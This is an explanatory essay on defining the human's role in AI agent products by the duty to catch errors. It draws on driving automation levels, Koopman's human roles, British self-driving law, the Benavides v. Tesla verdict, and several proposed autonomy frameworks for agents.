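# Defining the human's role in AI agent products by responsibility

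## What does it mean to define a role by responsibility?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal in several steps and acts through software, for example by sending messages, editing files or making payments. A chatbot asked about internet contracts is finished once it answers, but an agent can go on to compare offers, fill in the forms and write to the old supplier. People usually rank agent products by what the AI can do or how independently it acts. They can also sort them by the human's part, asking who has to catch the AI's mistakes. Products that run on the same model and do the same chores can differ in how much the owner must check, from everything to nothing.

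OpenAI sells AI agents called dots. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes their launch on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta released a similar agent, Muse. Each dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, which link ChatGPT to other software. When it has no assigned task, it looks for something useful to do, but it can then only read the user's apps, not change anything in them or send messages. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, drew up the invoice and held it until he approved it.

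Personal users at first needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to use dots. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI was adding them to the $20-a-month Plus plan. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company also opened them to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, who had been excluded at launch, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. In OpenAI's household examples for the wider public, a dot catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request "once you approve".

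### Capability, autonomy and the duty to catch errors

"Responsibility" is ambiguous here because it can mean both doing a job and answering for it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that dots "take on ongoing responsibility" and that the company helps to keep important decisions "in your hands". These can both be true because the dot and the user have different jobs. For example, a dot may watch for price drops, while the user must notice when it has misread the shop's refund policy.

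Defining a role by responsibility involves three concepts: capability, autonomy, and the duty to catch errors. Capability is how well a system can perform tasks, such as whether a dot finds the right receipt and reads the policy correctly. Autonomy is how much the system does between one point of human involvement and the next. A dot that stops before every purchase has less autonomy than one that buys without asking, even if both use the same model. The duty to catch errors is the obligation, set before anything goes wrong, to notice the AI's mistakes and act on them.

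Some software settings already separate an agent's capability from its autonomy. OpenAI gives workplace administrators one control for what a connected app can do and another for when ChatGPT asks before using it. Relaxing the second control raises the agent's autonomy without changing its capability. But neither control determines who has to find the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices without asking. A bookkeeper may have to check the payments every evening, the company that sold the agent may have to check them, or nobody may have considered who should. The agent's capability and autonomy are the same in each case.

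Capability and autonomy are properties of a working system that an outsider can measure or observe, while a duty exists because somebody assigned it in a contract, a statute, a professional rule or an employer's instructions. People confuse them because when a system makes fewer mistakes, its owner feels safe letting it run longer and checking it less often. Research has mostly started from the system's properties. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) reviewed several frameworks for agent autonomy, including the five levels of Feng and colleagues, and concluded that in all of them developers set the autonomy first and the human role follows from it. They add that in a workplace, the person who deals with the AI may not be the one who chose how autonomous it should be, or who formally answers for the consequences.

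### Who can end up with what

An agent can involve up to four parties. The provider is the company that builds the product and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with dots. The deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own work or services. OpenAI sells deployers a product called Presence, for agents that answer customers' questions, take approved actions in company systems and pass cases to people when needed. The user is the person who gives the agent its task and access. A third party is someone affected by the agent who neither uses it nor agreed to its terms.

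A household with a dot has a provider and a user but no deployer, and third parties can quickly become involved. Keverenge reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one into a thread about a meeting and have it find a time. Everyone else on the thread then deals with an agent they did not choose.

The duty to catch errors applies before an outcome occurs, and accountability means having to answer for that outcome afterwards. Liability is accountability that a court can enforce, usually by making someone pay. One person may carry all three, such as a sole trader who checks an agent's invoices, apologises for a wrong one and refunds the customer. When more people are involved, each of the three can fall to a different person.

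OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents agents that a team builds once and then shares. The builder decides when the people using the agent must approve an action. If the builder has it ask before every outgoing email, the colleague using the agent has the duty to read the email and stop a bad one. The builder has no such duty at that point, even though their instructions may have produced the bad email.

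A person can be accountable for an AI system's decision without having had a chance to catch its mistakes. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers, five of them in banking, about the AI systems in their jobs. In the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. The researchers distinguish authority, which is issuing a decision, from accountability, which is having to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. The bank staff were accountable for decisions that the system had the authority to make. Doctors in the same study who used diagnostic software kept both. The study shows that some workers are already in the bankers' position, but it has too few interviews to show how common that is.

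Liability can fall on someone other than the person who had the duty. Suppose a courier reverses a company van into a parked car. The courier had the duty to look, but the car's owner can usually claim the cost of the repair from the courier's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this rule vicarious liability. Similarly, if a clerk who approves an AI agent's bookings fails to check them, the clerk's employer may have to pay for the mistake.

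### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

A person can catch an agent's error at three moments: before the action, while the work is going on, or once it has finished.

Approval means that the system asks before acting and a person says yes or no. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the request as a card showing the app's name and the proposed action, which the user can decline or allow once. The check is stricter for purchases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار* (2026), the company's release notes, introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for American subscribers, on 13 November. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and payment card, then authorises the purchase by fingerprint or face.

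Users can change which actions an agent may take on its own. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a feature called Custom Rules, which lets users require approval for particular actions or block them. Some tasks, such as changing a password, always stay with the user. ChatGPT's plugins default to "Allow low-risk actions", a setting under which ChatGPT asks for approval only before sensitive steps, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the user's health data. When OpenAI extended that default to new health connections in September, it said that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

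An approval covers only the step shown on the approval card. *Use Grok Bot*, from the AI company xAI, states that approving an action by its agent "does not reverse work already completed". Most of that agent's actions run without a card. When a card does appear, the user can choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for matching actions in future, so a single tap may remove the check on all later actions of that kind. If the work began without the user, for instance on a schedule, the approval request expires after about ten minutes.

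Supervision means that a person watches the system and must notice, without being prompted, when to step in. The person has to decide when to look and what counts as going wrong. A dot's user can follow and redirect its work on a screen called Activity View, and can open the dot's cloud computer at any time. Since a dot works at night and between conversations, a user who relies on supervision alone will miss much of what it does.

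Review afterwards means that a person checks what the system produced or did after it has finished. A dot's profile lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has completed. Riley reported that OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because the agents "can still make mistakes". How much a review can fix depends on the action. The user can correct a draft and may get a payment back, but cannot unsend a rude message to a landlord.

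Dots use all of these together, often for one task. A user who has approved a purchase through Wallet still has to check the merchant's confirmation, since OpenAI warns that approval alone does not confirm an order. OpenAI also automatically reviews actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and its monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. These checks catch some errors before any person sees them. Neither the checks nor the presence of a button determines who has to find the errors that get through. A user who can inspect the agent's work has a chance to catch its mistakes, but has a duty to do so only if someone has assigned it, for example in the product's contract terms.

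### A household agent under three arrangements

A hypothetical household agent books appointments and travel, buys groceries and other goods, and pays the bills, taking 200 actions a month. Its chores are similar to those OpenAI advertises for dots. One month, a plumber sends the same $240 invoice twice under different invoice numbers, and the agent treats the second as a new bill. The model, the chores and the mistake stay the same in what follows.

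In the ask-first arrangement, the agent prepares each action and waits for approval. The householder has to read 200 requests a month and refuse the wrong ones. The request to pay the second invoice appears on the phone with the plumber's name, the sum and the date exactly as they are on the invoice. To refuse it, the householder must remember having already paid for that visit.

In the check-later arrangement, the agent acts without asking and keeps a list of all its actions. The householder has to go through the list to find and correct the errors. The two payments to the plumber appear some way apart on the list, among dozens of grocery purchases and bookings. By the time the householder spots them, the money has gone and somebody has to ask the plumber to return it.

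In the provider-checks arrangement, the agent again acts without asking and keeps the same list, but the company that sells the agent is responsible for finding the errors. The provider must detect the double payment and start recovering the money. The householder may read the list but has no duty to.

Moving from ask-first to check-later changes the agent's autonomy as well as the person's duty, since the agent stops 200 times a month under ask-first and never under check-later. Moving from check-later to provider-checks changes nothing about the agent, so a ranking by capability or autonomy would put the two products in the same place, even though the householder does all the checking under check-later and none under provider-checks.

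The arrangements determine only who should have checked the agent's actions, not who finally pays. If the agent skips the electricity bill, the electricity company will pursue the householder under every arrangement, because the householder signed the supply contract. Whether the householder can then recover anything from the provider depends on the terms and the law. Whoever is responsible for checking may also be unable to do it well. A householder may approve the hundred-and-fiftieth request of the month without reading it, and a provider cannot easily tell that the plumber came only once. For any real agent product, we therefore need to ask who is responsible for checking and whether they can do it.

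## What does driving automation show?

Drivers have shared their work with software for years, so engineers, lawmakers and courts have already had to decide who catches the software's mistakes. Most of them use terms from SAE International, an engineering association that first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is usually called J3016. It defines six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a typical driver could.

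### The SAE levels

The levels of driving automation differ in how they divide three jobs between the person and the system. The first is steering the car and controlling its speed. The second is watching the road and responding to what appears on it. The third is taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways in daylight.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure |
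|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person |
| 4 | System | System | System |

A Level 2 driver has to watch constantly, because the car may make a mistake without warning. A Level 3 user can look away but must take over at the car's request. They must also notice an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. A Level 4 user is a passenger while the system is on. If they sleep through the alert at the end of the motorway, the car stops safely on its own.

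SAE International states that a higher level of driving automation is not more sophisticated or otherwise superior, although the public tends to read the levels as a ranking of technology. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed tracks for decades, count as Level 4. A Level 3 car that can handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs much more capable software. The shuttle has the higher level because none of its passengers has to be ready to drive.

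The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the division of work it intends, so testing alone cannot reveal the level. The manufacturer also explains the user's role in the instructions, and the user keeps that role even if they neglect it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over, and a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

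In this respect the levels already work like a classification by duty, but J3016 imposes no requirements, and SAE International describes the roles as technical rather than legal. A traffic law, a contract or a court has to turn the expected role into a legal obligation.

### Koopman's modes and the "Level 2 loophole"

Philip Koopman, a car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the levels suit engineers better than drivers. In *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), he proposed five modes for public use, defined by what the person in the car has to do.

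| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for driving safety | What the person may be liable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help from the car | Person | The same as in ordinary driving |
| Supervised | Car | Person | Safety, unless the car does something a reasonable driver could not correct |
| Automated | Car | Car | Matters other than driving, such as securing cargo |
| Autonomous | Car | Car | Nothing, as there is no human driver |
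| Road testing | Car | Trained safety driver | The testing organisation is responsible for safety |

Koopman's modes group the levels differently. He places Level 3 with Level 2 under "supervised", although a Level 3 user need not watch the road. He explains in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a Level 3 car does not have to warn its user of every fault, so someone absorbed in a film might have to react at once to a wheel falling off. His automated and autonomous modes both correspond to Levels 4 and 5, but differ in whether a person still has to buckle in the children and deal with the aftermath of a crash.

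Two of the modes make the car responsible for driving safety. But a car cannot be held accountable, so this leaves open whether the manufacturer, the owner or the company running the fleet is responsible. The supervised mode is more precise because it makes the person responsible only for what they could reasonably have corrected, which excludes events such as a sudden swerve too fast for any driver to counter.

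Road testing has its own mode because immature software needs a specially trained supervisor. Koopman thinks an ordinary driver can't safely supervise a car that makes turns at intersections, and that such a car is probably a test vehicle. SAE International states that a test car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even with a safety driver on board. But the level depends on what the manufacturer intends, so the manufacturer can change it by declaring a different intention.

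Many American state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only to Levels 3, 4 and 5, so a company that calls its prototype Level 2 avoids those laws and can blame the person in the driver's seat for a crash. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". Whichever level the company claims, someone outside the car sees software driving and a person watching. The company might even claim Level 2 for a car with nobody inside, if a remote supervisor watches it and nine other cars.

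Koopman wants regulators to judge such cars by what they do. If a company markets a car as a robotaxi and it has no driver or driver controls, he would regulate it as a robotaxi whatever level the company claims. The loophole is a problem for any classification by responsibility in which the maker assigns the duty, because the maker has an interest in assigning it to someone else. Research on lapses of attention suggests that this person may also be unable to perform it.

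### The people behind driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver on board, but it still depends on people. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* describes six roles that people can perform on site or remotely. An operator continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as the steering. A supervisor watches the automation and must notice, without being prompted, when to step in. A decider answers the system's questions or approves its plans, and does not have to watch in between. A responder deals with open-ended problems, such as a crash or a stuck car. A person on standby waits to take up one of the other roles, and a maintainer charges, inspects and repairs the vehicle.

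Each role has its own safety duties. An operator has the duties of an ordinary driver, while a decider only has to take reasonable care over that decision. A person on standby must stay alert enough to respond in time, though the company is responsible for employing enough staff. Koopman keeps these roles separate from the SAE levels because a single Level 4 service can need all six roles.

Robotaxi companies dispute the decider's duty. Waymo runs about 3,000 robotaxis and had around 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not continuously monitor the cars. They respond to the cars' requests for information, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate American team, which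 handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle.

The industry says that the software does the driving and remains responsible for it. According to Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate that the vehicle is "always in charge" of the driving task. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, similarly said in 2023 guidance that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions.

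An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 tested this account. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

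*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports how seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, answered questions from the senator's staff. All seven said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. By that account, the car in Austin should have ignored the assistant's mistaken advice, but it followed it. All seven also refused to disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars rely on them. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the Austin incident, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

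Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, argues that the assistants have a driver's responsibility for the answers they give. He starts with a shuttle on a fixed path, whose driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. A driver who goes on red and hits someone is responsible for the crash. Koopman then changes the arrangement one step at a time:

1. The driver moves to a remote office and watches the road by video.
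2. A "stop" button and a "go" button replace the pedals.
3. Software does the routine stopping and starting, while the driver supervises.
4. The software no longer needs a supervisor. It contacts a person only when it cannot tell whether a light is red or green, and it moves off if that person presses "go".
5. The company renames this person a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

Koopman finds no step at which the person who presses "go" on a red light stops being responsible for the result. The companies could argue that at step 4 the button no longer moves the shuttle directly, because the software treats the person's answer as one input among many. Koopman replies that this makes little difference if the software almost always follows that answer. There would be no reason to ask the person if the answer could never change what the vehicle does.

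The job title matters to anyone the shuttle hits. A victim can sue a careless driver for negligence, and often the driver's employer too. If only a machine was driving, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, which Koopman says is more expensive and more likely to fail. Koopman is an engineer, not a lawyer, and the law is unsettled. Yoshida points out that nobody has clarified the legal consequences when an assistant's bad advice leads to a crash.

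The companies are right that an assistant is not a driver in the full sense. Someone who joins to answer one question cannot be expected to notice a cyclist the question did not cover. But the assistant still has a duty, limited to that question. This duty does not mean that the assistant should take the blame for a mistake. Koopman would hold employers accountable as well, and considers it unjust to blame workers when a company has put them in a position where mistakes are inevitable.

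### The user-in-charge in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the division of duties in law. Under the Act, the government, rather than the carmaker, decides whether a vehicle counts as self-driving. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must decide that it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. Regulators can fine the entity if it fails to do so.

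Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone who is in the car and in a position to control it while the self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, including when it speeds or runs a red light. They keep a driver's other duties, such as having insurance, making sure that children wear seat belts and staying fit to drive, so the drink-driving laws still apply to them.

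The duty to drive returns when the person takes control, or when they have had time to respond to a "transition demand", the car's request that they take over. The demand must give them enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. After that period the immunity ends, even if the person has done nothing. The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond, for instance by stopping.

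This protects the user-in-charge better than Level 3 alone would. Under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to notice some faults without a request to take over, whereas the British immunity lasts until the car has issued a request and the time allowed to respond has passed. For journeys with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself.

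Who compensates the victim of a crash is a separate question from who is immune from prosecution. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer generally pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove a software defect, the burden that worries Koopman. The British scheme has not yet been shown to work in practice. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

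### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has considered what a manufacturer owes when the driver is clearly responsible for watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

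McGee settled with the victims separately, and their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla had to pay over $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

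Tesla could be liable even if McGee had been careless. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have done more to keep them attentive. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The verdict suggests that the jury accepted at least some of these arguments. A manufacturer may therefore have to help with a duty that belongs to the driver. J3016 does not require such help. As Koopman notes, it leaves driver monitoring optional at Level 2.

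The verdict matters more for third parties than for users. Benavides Leon was a bystander and had no part in supervising the car. Marquette University Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending there in August 2026.

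Four business groups defend Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that the driver, McGee, overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims had faulted Tesla for leaving out three technologies: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was standard at the time, and that Florida law requires a product to be judged by what was known when it was made. They add that the extra braking could have caused other crashes by stopping cars for hazards that were not there.

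They also warn that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. That worry is reasonable for automatic braking, which would have been a further safety feature. It is less convincing for the other two technologies, which would have limited where drivers could use Autopilot and checked that they were supervising it. If a product is safe only under supervision, helping the supervisor is part of making it safe. The appeals court could still overturn the verdict under Florida law or cut the punitive damages. Florida's legislature could also limit manufacturers' liability. Electrek reports that a bill to do so died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

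### What carries over to AI agents

Researchers have modelled several sets of levels for AI agents on the driving levels, but Koopman's roles are easier to transfer. A user who answers an approval card is a decider, and a user who watches a dot in Activity View is a supervisor. Like the assistant in Austin, the person answering the card can take responsibility only for the question on it, and needs enough information to answer. Agent providers can also use a version of the Level 2 loophole by telling users to check everything, which keeps the duty on users no matter how rarely the product stops for a check.

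The British rules on handing back control are useful too. A provider that relies on a user to step in should give them time to do so, and decide what the agent does if they never answer. For a car, the safe choice is usually to stop. An agent can often stop safely too, for example before sending an email, but if it stops before paying an electricity bill, the householder may face a late fee.

Drivers, however, must pass a test on the rules of the road to get a licence, and they can lose it. Even remote assistants need one, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that half of Waymo's hold a foreign licence instead of an American one. The user of a dot needs only a subscription, and nobody tests whether they can recognise a fraudulent invoice.

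Driving is also a bounded task with public rules, and anyone watching can see a car run a red light. An agent that works across many apps has no such set of rules, and its errors can look like correct work, as paying the plumber's second invoice did. But the householder may have days to notice the error and can ask for the money back, while a driver has seconds to react and cannot undo a crash.

Finally, road vehicles have regulators. US safety officials began examining Waymo's school bus incidents in October 2025, and in December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The recall did not prevent the January incident, but investigators could establish what question the car had sent and how the remote assistant had replied. If a household agent pays a plumber twice, a public agency is unlikely to investigate what question the agent sent the householder.

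## How do current levels for AI agents describe the human?

Researchers, companies and think tanks have proposed numbered levels for AI agents, many modelled on the levels of driving automation. The schemes use different criteria, such as how often an agent involves its user or how much control the user keeps. Most describe what a person can do at each level, but few state who has to notice the agent's errors.

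### Feng and colleagues' five user roles

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. To show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed, they follow one agent through five levels. It keeps the same model, computer and tools for browsing, writing and running code. Each time, the user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

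| Level | User's role | What the user can do | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct all the work, calling on the agent when needed | The user finds and reads reports, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out tasks, change the agent's work and take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
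| 3 | Consultant | Answer questions, comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over | The agent asks which topics to explore and shows the user its references |
| 4 | Approver | Choose which actions need approval, accept or reject them, and supply passwords | The agent picks the data itself and asks only for logins, an access key and approval of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything |

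Feng and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that waits in the background until the user calls on it, as their example of Level 1. They place OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, at Level 2. The name of Level 4, "approver", can mislead, because the user does not approve every action. A Level 4 agent contacts its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues regard an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy.

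The five roles describe what a user can do about a mistake. Suppose the agent cites a study that does not exist. An operator, at Level 1, would probably find out when they tried to read it. Feng and colleagues mention nearly the same case at Level 2, where a user who sees the agent inventing references can take over the work. At Level 3, the agent shows the user its references so the user can confirm they are reliable. At Level 4, nothing draws the user's attention to the false study, because an invented reference does not block the work. An observer, at Level 5, might find it in the logs or the finished report, but could only switch the agent off in the meantime.

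The user's chance of catching the mistake therefore shrinks as the level rises. But Feng and colleagues do not say who has to look for the mistake at any level. They come closest at Level 3, where the agent asks the user to check something specific. They say good monitoring tools will be critical at Level 5 for knowing when to use the off-switch. Those tools help only if somebody is watching them, but Feng and colleagues do not make this the user's job.

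### Autonomy as a design choice, and certificates for it

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy need not rise with its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at regular intervals, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also treat autonomy as separate from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may process figures all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop often to ask for advice.

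They think safety tests often miss this distinction. Some AI companies treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs its user to approve a single step. A test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, although its user can make it about as risky as the first with one click.

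Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make the choice of level visible to others. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would send an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays within the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

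The tests would be "assisted evaluations". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the tester adds the kind of help an approver gives, then a consultant's, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level reflects the least human involvement it needs to succeed.

This procedure does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An agent may fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval or because it is not good enough to finish alone, and either would lower its level. An agent that passes can also still make errors. If the target were 95%, a Level 5 agent could fail one task in twenty, and the certificate would not specify who has to spot those failures.

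### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version of the driving levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. It classifies systems by how far they can act without external direction or control, and calls the person or group directing the agent the "principal."

| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
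|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 | A single task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot released in 2022, at A.2, and a Waymo car at A.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that could operate a computer, shares A.3 with AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. A bad move in Go harms nobody, so they also rate each system's effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its abilities. Claude scores higher than AlphaGo on all three.

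SAE International's driving levels state separately who steers, who watches the road and who takes over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine these jobs, so their levels are less specific. At A.2 the principal presumably has to watch, since they must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the principal answers the system's important questions, but the definition doesn't specify who watches in between.

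They describe the human's role more explicitly when discussing ChatGPT-3.5 than when defining its level, stating that a person has to verify its outputs and make sure they are accurate. They also recommend more oversight for more autonomous systems, from periodic review at A.1 to possibly continuous monitoring at A.4. But "the principal" can be a whole group, so in a company the term doesn't specify whether a clerk, a manager or an outside supplier should do the monitoring.

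### Interface's link between levels and liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, connects agents' levels to liability. Its five levels depend mainly on control, meaning who decides when the agent acts and who decides how it completes the task. They also reflect how broad the agent's tasks are and whether it can reach the open internet. The brief's guiding principle, taken from Britain's automated vehicle laws, is that liability should move towards developers as users lose control. Developers include whoever builds the underlying model or the software around it.

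The brief is inconsistent about the level at which liability starts to shift away from users. According to its summary, users carry most of the liability at Levels 1 and 2, the shift starts at Levels 3 and 4, and developers carry more of it at Level 5. According to the main text, liability stays with users through Level 3 and shifts away from them at Levels 4 and 5. If a Level 3 agent ordered the wrong goods, the claim against the developer would be stronger under the summary than under the main text.

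Interface's levels are meant to help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. Interface also suggests that strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were careful, might suit Level 5 agents and perhaps some Level 4 agents that lack safeguards such as approval for transactions.

Interface wants users to keep some responsibility at the top level, because otherwise they might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It expects them to choose an agent with care and oversee it as far as they can. Developers should provide opportunities for oversight, and safeguards for when it falls short. Both therefore have duties before anything goes wrong, but Interface does not say which of them must notice a particular error.

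Interface also hopes that developers would add approval steps to reduce their liability. That could produce better controls, but it could also encourage a version of the "Level 2 loophole", in which a company adds approval requests that users cannot realistically assess and then treats those users as in charge. Interface proposes a test based on how a reasonable average person would interact with the system. This test would help only if courts applied it to the requests as well as to the user's answers.

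### ExxonMobil's allowed levels

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that staff at the oil company ExxonMobil developed for approving the company's own AI systems. The scheme gives each system one level for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The allowed level depends on how much accountability the company is willing to accept.

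Reviewers first rate the system's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level allowed on a scale from A1 to A5. They then look for an allowed level with acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

- **A1:** A person calls on the system for each task and corrects its errors directly.
- **A2:** The system gives advice, and people carry out all the actions.
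- **A3:** The system acts under supervision. A person must approve its actions, or there must be a way to reverse them or limit the damage.
- **A4:** People set goals and limits in advance but do not supervise each step.
- **A5:** People set policies, and the organisation is accountable for what the system does within them.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. A supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company restricts it to advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well.

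This scheme states more clearly than the others who handles errors, at least up to A3. At A4, Zheng and colleagues explain that failures usually come from design mistakes, but they do not assign anyone to notice failures while the system is running. At the lower levels, they argue that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation from the engineering system, yet they restrict that system partly because no independent record exists to verify its answers against. The engineers who review its recommendations lack that record too, and the paper does not report how many bad ones they have caught.

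### Two products at the same level

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used the five user roles to classify 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. One was HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents that work on their internal data. Once deployed, a Breeze agent can start by itself when the data change and run without approval, which puts it at Level 5. HubSpot leaves it to the business to provide the safeguards specific to each agent.

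Suppose such an agent merges the records of two customers with the same name, and the business has to find the mistake and take responsibility for it. Suppose a rival company sells an identical agent, but promises in its contract to check every change to the records and pay for any mistakes. Both agents are at Level 5 and would get the same test results, but only the first product requires the business to have someone go through the records. The household agent's check-later and provider-checks arrangements differ in the same way.

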